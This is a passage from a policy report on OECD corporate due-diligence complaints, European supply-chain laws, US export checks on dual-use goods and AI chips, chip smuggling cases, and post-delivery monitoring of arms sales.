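| Rejected at the first assessment | 26 |
| Accepted, and the parties reached agreement | 7 |
| Accepted, no agreement, contact point found a breach | 7 |
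| Accepted, no agreement and no ruling of a breach | 16 |

One closed complaint in eight therefore ended in agreement. The rejections partly reflect who complained. Contact points accepted 86% of closed complaints involving campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs), but only 39% of those from individuals. Accepted cases took 29 months on average, about twice as long as the OECD recommends. Companies have become more willing to negotiate. They had refused mediation in 64% of the cases that ended without agreement in 2023, and 39% in 2025. But only a quarter of mediated cases led to agreement in 2025, down from 73% in 2023.

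An agreement does not always bring victims a remedy, because it may only commit a company to rewriting a policy. OECD Watch (2015), a network of civil society groups, reviewed 250 complaints from a 15-year period and concluded that companies were almost never held accountable. Its report *The State of Remedy under the OECD Guidelines* (2018) found that 73% of the cases from NGOs and communities that ended in 2017 brought victims no remedy of any kind. Its *2021 State of Remedy* (2022) reported that only 2 of the 22 cases concluded in 2021 reached full agreement. The network campaigns for binding laws, which gives it a reason to stress failure, but the OECD's own figures are not much more encouraging.

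Contact points also rarely find out whether companies followed their recommendations. Sixteen of the cases concluded in 2024 had plans for a follow-up, yet contact points reported only six follow-ups on recommendations in 2025. In two of the six, the company had done everything recommended, in two it had done nothing, and in two the contact point drew no conclusion.

A public finding can still help complainants later. In 2022 the British contact point ruled that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, had readmitted a Thai company without proper due diligence on alleged abuses in Cambodia. The parties resumed talks in January 2025 and reached an agreement on the underlying dispute, nearly six years after the complaint.

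A Norwegian case concerned the harm a technology company can do by leaving a country. The phone company Telenor sold its Myanmar business to a Lebanese investment group after the military coup, and 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar complained in July 2021. The two sides signed a memorandum that included exploring a fund or other support for people whose digital records put them at risk, but they later disagreed over it. In December 2025, more than four years after the complaint, the contact point found that Telenor's due diligence had been insufficient and recommended that it keep working on such support.

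### Privacy International against Gamma

On 1 February 2013 the campaign group Privacy International and four other organisations complained to the British contact point about Gamma International UK. Gamma sold FinFisher, spyware that lets police read and record what is on a target's device. The complainants alleged that Bahrain's authorities had used it against democracy activists, whom the security forces then detained and in some cases tortured. They also argued that Gamma still had leverage because it could withhold the regular updates the spyware needed to stay ahead of security software.

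According to the UK National Contact Point (2013), Gamma replied that it sold only to the police and security forces of sovereign states. It said its contracts required it to keep customers' names secret, so it would neither confirm nor deny a sale to Bahrain. It said it was considering a civil rights policy but was unsure it could carry one out. It also argued that a remote off-switch was impractical because no customer would buy a system the seller could shut down.

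The contact point accepted the complaint in June 2013. Neither side had provided direct evidence of a sale, but a technical analysis of the spyware sent to Bahraini activists had found links to sites registered to Gamma and features like those it advertised. The head of a sister company had suggested in the press that the activists might have received a stolen demonstration copy.

Mediation failed. According to OECD Watch, Gamma sent an outside lawyer who had no authority to make decisions and did not know the technology. The two sides met once and then exchanged written statements.

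In its final statement of December 2014, the contact point found that Gamma had breached the guidelines. The company had no adequate due diligence process and no policy commitment to human rights. But the contact point could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, so it did not establish that Gamma was linked to the abuses there. It recommended that Gamma take account of international evidence and government advice as well as sanctions lists, join industry schemes for good practice, be more open, and cooperate with official remedy processes if it found that customers had misused its products.

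In November 2015 the UK National Contact Point asked Privacy International and Gamma for an update, and Gamma did not reply. The contact point's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016) concluded that Gamma had made "no progress (or effort)" towards the recommendations. Gamma had stopped actively trading in 2013 but still existed legally. Privacy International's update described leaked files that appeared to show Gamma communicating with a Bahraini customer between 2010 and 2012. The files were leaked in August 2014, after the contact point had drafted its final statement.

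After three years of correspondence, the complaint had produced a finding about Gamma's procedures but no remedy. The contact point could make that finding only because the guidelines require a company to have a due diligence process, which outsiders can judge without knowing its customers. It could not determine whether Gamma had helped to harm anyone, because Gamma kept its customer list secret and the contact point had no power to force disclosure.

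The same groups complained in Germany about Trovicor, another surveillance company, with even less success. The German contact point considered the allegations about Bahrain unsubstantiated and offered to mediate only on the company's management system. The complainants refused, and the contact point closed the case in May 2014.

### The binding laws

After 25 years of these complaints, OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) argued that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly. Several European laws have turned parts of the OECD process into legal duties.

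| Law | Companies covered | Main sanctions | Customers' use of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU conflict minerals regulation (2017) | Importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold above set volumes | Notice to correct failings | Outside the law |
| French vigilance law (2017) | At least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide | Court orders, penalty payments, damages | Not named in the law |
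| German supply chain act (2021) | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | Fines of up to 2% of turnover for large companies; exclusion from public contracts | The supply chain ends at delivery |
| EU due diligence directive (2024, since amended) | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Outside the law |

The EU minerals regulation has applied since January 2021. Unlike the US rule, it covers conflict zones anywhere in the world, and it applies to importers of ores and metals rather than makers of finished goods. Importers must follow the OECD's guidance on minerals and have independent auditors examine their work. EU lawmakers left open whether national authorities should be able to punish importers that persistently fail to comply, and told the European Commission to consider this in its reviews of the regulation every three years.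 Any effect on violence in Congo would be hard to isolate, because the US rule had already influenced the same trade for a decade.

France's law requires large companies to publish a vigilance plan and carry it out. The plan must include a map of the risks, regular checks on subsidiaries and suppliers, measures against serious harm, a channel for warnings and a way to monitor the results. France's Constitutional Council struck out the planned fines before the law took effect, so the law is enforced through the courts. Anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a judge to order a company to comply, and victims can sue for damages if they prove that a breach caused their loss.

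In December 2023, a Paris court became the first to rule on the content of a plan. A postal workers' union had sued La Poste, the state-owned postal company, after undocumented migrants were found working for its subcontractors. The court held that La Poste's risk map was too general to show where the risks were. It ordered the company to draw up a better map, use it as the basis for checking subcontractors, consult unions on the warning channel and publish a real monitoring system. But it left the choice of protective measures to the company and set no penalty payments. An appeal court upheld the judgment in June 2025. The case shows that a French court will judge the quality of a plan as well as check that one exists, though the orders concerned the plan and not the workers' conditions.

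Germany's act, which took effect in 2023, relies on a public authority, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, for enforcement. Companies must analyse risks in their own business and at direct suppliers, and need to look further up the chain only when they have specific indications of abuse. In September 2025 the federal cabinet approved a bill to abolish companies' annual reports and keep fines only for serious breaches, and the government told the office to stop examining the reports. This removed paperwork that had little value for victims, but it also took away the office's most regular source of information about what companies were doing.

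The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive was the most ambitious of these laws when governments adopted it in 2024. It would have covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and given victims a common right to sue across the EU. Under pressure from business and some national governments, EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to raise the thresholds to those in the table, drop the common right to sue and postpone the duties to July 2029. They completed the changes in early 2026.

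Even the original directive barely covered end use. It applies to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". Downstream, this chain includes only partners who distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf. It excludes customers who use the product and the entire downstream side of services. A company that sells cloud computing or access to an AI model therefore has no duty under this definition to examine what its customers do. Courts may have to settle whether running the model for a customer counts as the company's own operation.

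The directive also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of a weapon or dual-use product (one with both civil and military uses) from the chain of activities once a government has authorised its export. Lawmakers left those risks to the export licence, so protection depends on how well officials check the export.

The law firm Freshfields notes that the directive and national supply chain laws apply to certain AI-related risks. Given these definitions, the clearest examples are on the supply side, such as the treatment of workers who label training data.

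The effects of these laws on workers and communities remain largely unmeasured. The directive will have no results until companies start complying. The French and German laws cover many kinds of harm in many countries, so researchers can't compare a single count of abuses the way they compared counts of battles in Congo. They could compare suppliers of companies just above and just below the size threshold, but many suppliers sell to both groups.

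### Who pays the auditor

Much of the evidence under these laws comes from auditors, whom the audited company often chooses and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, that tested how much this arrangement matters.

Gujarat already required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system and left the rest under the old one, as the comparison group. The new system changed several things at once:

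- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so factories could not choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented them to let factories pass.

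Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the honesty or skill of particular auditors.

The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

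The experiment cannot show which changes mattered most, because the factories received all of them together. It also took place under unusually favourable conditions, since engineers could measure the smoke again and the regulator could shut a factory down. By contrast, a second auditor who visits a mine a month later may find that the armed group has left, and a disclosure rule may carry no penalty for a bad report.

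Even so, the results are a strong reason to distrust a clean audit paid for by the company being audited. An industry scheme could copy most of the design by collecting fees from all its members, assigning auditors at random and repeating some of the audits. If an army is using the product, the obstacle would be access, because the auditor would need the army's permission to check anything.

### The 2026 guidance on AI

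The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026. It applies the six steps to three overlapping groups of companies. The first supplies what AI developers need, including data, money, chips and cloud computing. The second designs, builds, deploys or operates AI systems. The third uses AI in its own business, as a bank or a hospital might. Most of the practical advice is for the second group.

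The OECD advises these developers to consider who will use a system, where, and what misuse they can reasonably foresee. It lists police, courts and intelligence agencies among the users who affect the risk, and conflict zones among the risky places. A developer with thousands of customers can set criteria that flag risky sales, then examine those sales more closely before approving them, instead of investigating every customer equally.

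After a sale, the developer can still restrict support, updates or access to the servers that run the system. A developer that controls the servers in effect has the remote off-switch that Gamma said no customer would accept. If the developer keeps a customer despite abuses, the OECD suggests explaining the decision publicly and continuing to monitor the relationship.

The guidance contains no advice specific to armed forces. Its list of high-risk uses, drawn from other frameworks, includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as policing, courts and border control, but not the selection of military targets. However, one of its examples of grave harm is a system that tracks the movements and daily habits of a group "to facilitate actions against them", and an army's intelligence branch could use AI in this way. The guidance has no exemption from due diligence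 for developers whose customers are states.

A state customer can also change the law, and under the OECD's guidelines a company's first obligation is to obey domestic law. Where that law conflicts with human rights, the OECD advises companies to state their commitment to those rights before deployment, press the government to meet its obligations, and consider staying out or withdrawing. It gives little guidance on how to do this when the government is also the buyer and the contract is secret. Its advice on publishing due diligence also allows for security concerns, which a defence supplier could cite to disclose very little.

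OECD Watch called the guidance a useful resource but criticised it for not addressing governments as users of AI, and as potential misusers in repressive states. It also wanted a fuller account of the harms AI can do. The criticism about governments is fair. The guidance's general process covers governments, but a sales manager deciding on a ministry's order would find much more help with screening the customer than with refusing or restraining it.

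A complaint to a National Contact Point is the main way to hold a company to the guidance. Complaints about information and communication companies, a category that includes AI developers, reached 13 in 2025, nearly double the historical average. The OECD expects the contact points' role in AI cases to develop. Anyone complaining about a military AI contract would face the same difficulty as Privacy International did in its complaint against Gamma, because the company could keep its customer's use of the model secret.

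## Export checks on dual-use goods and AI chips

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for checking what foreign buyers do with dual-use goods. Its inspectors catch some buyers that have passed goods on or that do not exist at the address they gave. But they visit very few buyers, BIS has often failed to act on their findings, and restricted American chips have kept turning up in Russian weapons and in China.

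### How BIS checks a buyer

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the five steps of an end-use check: choosing a shipment, scheduling the visit, inspecting, recording the result and following up.

A BIS export compliance specialist searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky sales and proposes which to check. BIS refuses licences for sensitive goods to Russia and Belarus, so for those countries the specialist mainly looks for transshipment, where a buyer in a third country forwards the goods. The specialist then tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy.

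At the site, the officer looks for the goods, confirms how the company is using them and collects evidence. The analyst should record the results and a recommended rating within five days, and a supervisor makes the final decision. There are three ratings:

- Favourable: the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the law allow.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of a violation, such as diversion.
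- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company refused access or nobody could find it.

The analyst must put a buyer rated unfavourable or unverified on an internal watch list, so that licensing staff examine its later applications more closely. An unfavourable rating also requires an investigative lead, which may become a legal case. The analyst can propose adding an unverified buyer to the published Unverified List, which brings tighter restrictions.

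BIS had 11 officers and one analyst stationed abroad during the period the auditors examined. It sends pairs of agents to countries these staff don't cover, where they carry out 25 to 30 checks in a week, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024). Each of these countries gets a visit only every two or three years.

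In some places BIS relies on Commerce Department staff whose main job is to promote American exports. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report on firearms, points out that the same official might introduce a US gun maker to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor.

### What the exporter has to do

Since BIS visits so few buyers, most of the screening falls to the seller. Officials can fine an exporter for an illegal shipment even if it did not know about the violation, but the penalties are heavier if it knew. US regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true, and officials may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A seller that deliberately avoids asking who its customer is may therefore count as having known.

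An exporter needs to find out who is buying and why, and to stop the sale when the answers do not fit together. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes one prosecution in which a Florida company called Janford Realtor was allegedly a front for buying AI chips. A mismatch like a property firm ordering AI chips should lead the exporter to ask questions.

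BIS publishes advice on how to run a compliance programme, but it does not require companies to include any particular element or to let outsiders review the programme. The Senate report, written by the subcommittee's majority staff, examined four chipmakers whose products investigators have repeatedly found in Russian weapons: AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. As of September 2024, none of the four had a programme that fully followed BIS's advice. BIS had not reviewed any of their programmes since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It reviewed four programmes across the semiconductor industry between October 2021 and May 2024.

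BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that voluntary cooperation works better than a rule, partly because manufacturers and distributors run different businesses. Although BIS has the power to demand records and fine companies, it also worried that the subcommittee's requests for company records might make the four chipmakers less cooperative.

### The 2026 audits

The inspector general's audit of 4 May 2026 covered fiscal years 2022 and 2023 (October 2021 to September 2023). BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks in that period, 676 of which mainly concerned Russia or Belarus.

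| Rating | Checks | Required follow-up | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | None | They reviewed 25 of these checks |
| Unfavourable | 38 | Watch list and investigative lead | 7 had no lead |
| Unverified | 94 | Watch list | 26 buyers added on time, 53 late, 15 never |

BIS took as long as 706 days after closing a check to add a buyer to the watch list, and it added 19 of the buyers only after the auditors asked about them. It put none of the 29 buyers from 2022 and only 8 of the 65 from 2023 on the published Unverified List. One company did not answer the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

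The auditors reviewed 157 checks in detail. For 111 of them (71%), BIS's case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. Staff later produced documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's account of the visit. The auditors selected every unfavourable and unverified check but only a few favourable ones, so the 71% can't be applied to all 676 checks. The missing evidence is still a serious failing, because BIS would need evidence most for the unfavourable and unverified checks.

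The specialists also selected shipments haphazardly. Most of the eight did not mention using BIS's official guide to choosing targets, and one was not familiar with it. One searched a year of transactions, while another went back five years. None of the eight carried out a risk assessment.

BIS's computer systems made export checks harder. The Senate staff found that the main systems dated from 2006, and that searching the licensing database for a company under "Inc." could miss the same company under "Incorporated". A senior official told the auditors that searching for suspicious shipments was like looking for a needle in a haystack.

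BIS had opened 290 cases about exports to Russia or Belarus and closed seven. A case usually takes four or five years, so the auditors decided that seven closed cases were too few to judge how well BIS punishes violators.

The same office had reported many of these problems in March 2020. It found that specialists chose shipments in different ways, that some data were inaccurate, and that checks stayed open for years because no supervisor had given a final rating. BIS agreed to write standard procedures. The 2026 audit found that the resulting guides contained instructions for entering data into the case system but too little on how to find high-risk shipments.

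BIS accepted four of the audit's six recommendations. It objected to the auditors' statement that officers check less than 1% of exported items each year, arguing that most US exports fall outside its authority and that many, such as farm products, pose little risk. The objection is fair, and a better measure would be the share of sensitive, BIS-controlled goods that officers check.

BIS also argued that the checks were effective because almost 20% of those aimed at Russia and Belarus did not have a favourable result. That figure combines the 5.6% of checks (38 of 676) in which officers found signs of a violation with the 13.9% they could not complete. The results suggest that analysts were looking in sensible places, but they don't cover diverted shipments that nobody checked. The auditors concluded that BIS had no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

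BIS refused to work out how many checks it needs, saying an arbitrary target would make officers rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks, and asked it to reconsider.

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), covered China and Hong Kong. It found that BIS approved 642 checks on goods already shipped there in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, a period with about 9.35 million exports. Of those checks, 99 were still listed as open in the case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of the 99, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted both recommendations but disputed the overall finding that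 its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement.

Limited funding explains some of this. The Senate report found that, after inflation, BIS's budget for its core export work had been roughly flat since 2010, while the number of licence applications had doubled since 2012. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a separate report on BIS's staffing, found that total funding rose 52% after inflation between 2013 and 2024. More than half of the new posts went to an office that protects US communications technology and does not control exports, which helps reconcile the two findings. Congress has since approved a 23% increase for fiscal 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. More officers would allow more visits, but would not have fixed the failure to put the 15 missing buyers on a watch list,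 which required only an analyst to enter the names and a supervisor to check that it was done.

### The odds of a check

Even a low rate of checking can be a threat to a smuggler who ships often. Suppose that each shipment has a 1% chance of a check, independent of the others. The chance that ten diverted shipments all escape is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 90.4%. The chance of at least one check is the remainder:

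1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%, and for fifty shipments, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

Good targeting raises these odds without adding inspectors. If analysts choose well enough that each diverted shipment has a 10% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check is 65.1% across ten such shipments and 99.5% across fifty.

A check does little harm to the smuggler unless BIS acts on the result. In the Russia audit, BIS put 26 of 94 unverified buyers (28%) on the watch list on time. If every check on a diverted shipment ends in an unverified rating, and BIS lists 28% of those buyers on time, the chance that a diverted shipment leads to an on-time listing is 0.28% without targeting and 2.8% with it.

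| | Ten diverted shipments | Fifty diverted shipments |
|---|---|---|
| At least one check, no targeting | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| At least one check, good targeting | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| At least one prompt listing, no targeting | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| At least one prompt listing, good targeting | 24.5% | 75.4% |

With these figures, good targeting with poor follow-up still works better than perfect follow-up without targeting, but poor follow-up loses much of the benefit of targeting.

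The real rate of checking is far below 1%. China and Hong Kong had 642 checks among 9.35 million exports, or about one in 14,600. At that rate, the chance of at least one check among fifty shipments would be 0.3%. Even if targeting made diverted shipments a hundred times more likely than average to be checked, that chance would be only about 29%. The export total includes many harmless goods, so the rate for sensitive ones must be higher, but nobody outside BIS can work out by how much.

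The calculations also treat the risk on each shipment as independent. One check with a bad result could lead investigators to the buyer's other purchases, which would make the check more useful than the table suggests. But a smuggler using a shell company can abandon it once BIS lists it and register another. Advance notice also helps smugglers, because a company that knows the date of a visit may be able to borrow the missing goods.

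### What the controls did to Russia

President Biden announced the controls in February 2022 with the stated aim of cutting off more than half of Russia's high-tech imports. The best evidence on their effect comes from the KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics. According to a summary of its work by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the controls at first made it harder for Russia to obtain the goods most critical on the battlefield, but imports of those goods had largely returned to their pre-war level by the end of 2023.

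Much of the trade had moved to other countries. Exports by the four American chipmakers to Armenia and Georgia together nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. By 2023, their exports to Armenia were almost 12 times their 2021 level. A jump of this size in a small country is an obvious reason to investigate, though some of the buyers may have been honest. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS carried out only five Russia-related checks in Armenia and none in Georgia. The Senate staff counted 1,304 Russia-related checks worldwide in those years. The auditors counted 676, probably because they included only checks that BIS's system classed as *primarily* about Russia or Belarus.

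The controls may have had an effect even though imports returned to their pre-war level. Russia was fighting a large war by 2023 and would presumably have bought far more chips than in peacetime if it could have ordered them freely. If the totals are in dollars, they may also reflect higher prices, since a Russian factory that buys through a chain of middlemen gets fewer chips for the same money. Delays and inferior substitutes would also hurt Russia's army. To measure the price increases and delays, researchers would need to compare the price and delivery time of a particular chip for Russian importers with those for buyers elsewhere.

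There is therefore only weak evidence that the controls reduced Russia's supply for long, and good evidence that Russia found ways around them. Import totals are also only an indirect measure of how many missiles and drones Russia could build, which is the important outcome for people in Ukraine.

### Smuggled AI chips

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips used for artificial intelligence. The US government wanted to preserve its lead in a technology that can help design weapons and run surveillance systems. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) found that companies responded by updating their compliance programmes. But in August 2024 the New York Times reported that the restricted chips were widely available in China.

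Faisal describes a common route by which chips reach China in four US prosecutions. A front company buys the hardware legally from an American supplier, the paperwork names a customer who never takes delivery, and a broker in South-East Asia sends the shipment on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) also reports alleged relabelling of goods. The first sale can look proper, so a seller that screens only its direct customer may find nothing wrong.

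On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that the prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" in the scheme. If the charge is true, a careful check on customers could still have failed, because someone inside the seller was helping them.

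The total volume of smuggling is unknown. Faisal counts about $974 million of hardware across the four US cases, in which prosecutors have charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. This sum leaves out every shipment that investigators missed and includes allegations that no court has yet tested.

### What Nvidia knew about its customers

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

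Senators focused on Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Huang said that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips, and had found no proof that Megaspeed had. The Justice Department is also investigating. Some attempts to inspect shipments were refused, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If a BIS officer were refused an inspection, the rating would be unverified, and the customer should go on the watch list even without proof of diversion.

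Nvidia's defence is that it did not know. A Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department had told the company about Megaspeed, Gioino reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). The letters could matter a great deal because the legal definition of knowledge includes conscious disregard of the facts, and a seller that carried on after a specific official warning would have difficulty disproving that. Lawmakers are also examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

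### Licences for data centres

Many buyers of AI chips are data-centre companies that rent out computing power. Their customers are the real end users and can work from anywhere. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Senator Tim Scott, in opening the hearing, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A BIS officer visiting such a data centre could find every server in place and still miss the use that the controls were meant to prevent.

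US policy on these countries has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, but withdrew it within months. On 16 November 2026 it announced new restrictions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they limit sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and require licences for shipments to five more countries. The restrictions include an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

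The rule took effect on 19 November. Within a week, Nvidia had halted chip shipments to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Licensing can change a seller's conduct much faster than disclosure can. It is too early to know whether fewer chips will reach Chinese developers. Smugglers may move to countries the rule does not cover, much as the trade in chips for Russia moved to Armenia. The rule will also hurt honest customers in South-East Asia.

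### Chips that report their location

Congress is considering whether some of the checking could be built into the chips. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism that reliably shows whether an exported advanced chip has been diverted. In November 2026, negotiators were considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

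One possible way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal, or ping, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip might have moved or the network might be busy.

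The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

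The bill may not lead to pings at all, because it would also accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that a company could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled audit and argues for random or short-notice inspections. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to BIS's current practice of announcing its visits.

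A reliable location ping would make it much harder to ship a chip to China unnoticed, and it could cover every chip instead of one shipment in thousands. But, like a visit from BIS, it would not reveal who was using the chip over the internet. The data-centre operator would have to investigate its tenants to find that out.

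## Monitoring weapons after delivery to armed forces

A government that sells weapons to a foreign army usually makes the buyer promise how it will use them, and may send inspectors after delivery. American inspectors mostly check that the army still has the weapons and stores them safely, and rarely find out what the army fired them at. Audits show that the inspectors got better at tracking sensitive weapons in Ukraine and worse at it in Israel, but there is very little evidence on whether their work protects civilians.

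### Two American programmes

A foreign army can buy American weapons from the US government, or directly from an American company with a State Department licence. The Pentagon monitors government-to-government sales under a programme called Golden Sentry, and the State Department monitors commercial sales under one called Blue Lantern (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The law requires both programmes to provide "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients respect US conditions on how they use, pass on and protect the weapons.

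| Programme | What it covers | What officials check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern | Licensed commercial sales | Whether the buyer and the order are genuine, and whether the goods arrived | Selected cases, before or after shipment |
| Golden Sentry, routine | All government-to-government transfers | Whatever embassy staff can observe during other duties | At least once a quarter |
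| Golden Sentry, enhanced | Designated sensitive items | Every item by serial number, and the security of the store | Every year |

Blue Lantern works much like the Commerce Department's checks on dual-use goods. The State Department compares licence applications with a watch list of about 295,000 names and investigates some of the matches. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department began more than 390 checks in fiscal 2025 and closed more than 350, of which 27% were unfavourable. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that commercial arms licences came to $226.8 billion that year, so there was roughly one check for every $580 million of licensed sales.

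The most common reason for an unfavourable result was that somebody refused to cooperate (55 cases). In 29 cases officials had damaging information about a foreign party or considered it unreliable, and in 20 they could not confirm the order or the delivery. Misuse of a weapon was not among the leading reasons, although damaging information about a buyer could include a record of abuse. Blue Lantern's main strength is that officials can check a buyer and refuse the licence before the weapon leaves the country.

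Golden Sentry mainly operates after delivery. The Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs it through military staff at US embassies. A routine check can involve little scrutiny. On one visit that GAO auditors joined, staff saw American helicopters undergoing maintenance at a foreign base and filled in a form.

An enhanced check is much more thorough. One official told GAO that when he counted missiles, he also checked the seals on their containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering. Items that required enhanced checks in January 2024 included Stinger and Javelin missiles and portable night-vision devices, but not ordinary unguided bombs.

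DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) explains how the agency chooses items for enhanced monitoring. An item qualifies if its loss could reveal important American technology or break secure communications, or if it is small enough for terrorists to smuggle and use. The criteria do not include the risk that the army buying the weapon will itself use it unlawfully.

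DSCA also sends teams from Washington to inspect the embassy staff's work and the recipient's stores. Under the agency's manual, *End Use Monitoring*, about 15 days before a visit the embassy and the recipient agree on which items the team will see at each site. Serial numbers limit the harm from this notice, since a unit cannot show a borrowed missile in place of a lost one. But the unit would have time to repair a fence or bring back vehicles it had lent to a militia.

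### Possession and use

US law recognises three kinds of violation. An army commits a security violation if it leaves its missiles in an unlocked shed, a transfer violation if it gives them to a militia without American permission, and a purpose violation if it uses them for a purpose the agreement does not allow. Unless the agreement sets other terms, the permitted purposes include internal security and legitimate self-defence, and most governments would claim one of these for almost any attack.

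An inspector can find the first two kinds of violation by visiting a storeroom, but finding a purpose violation requires establishing which weapon hit a building, who was inside and what the attackers knew. If the army reports that it has fired a missile, the inventory is in order whether the target was a school or a tank.

Pentagon officials said that Golden Sentry is designed to verify that recipients still have the equipment and protect it, not to check how they use it, according to GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), a report on Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador. The officials said they relied mainly on outside reports to learn of misuse, but they had not considered looking into the ones GAO found.

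Guatemala's government allegedly misused Jeeps from the Pentagon several times between 2018 and 2021. In one case, the Pentagon concluded that the government had sent the Jeeps to intimidate US embassy officials. The Pentagon and the State Department kept no record of most of the allegations. The Miami Herald reported in 2018 that military police in Honduras had injured and killed civilians with American-made rifles, but officials investigated no allegations of misuse there between 2017 and 2021, according to Air Force Times (2022).

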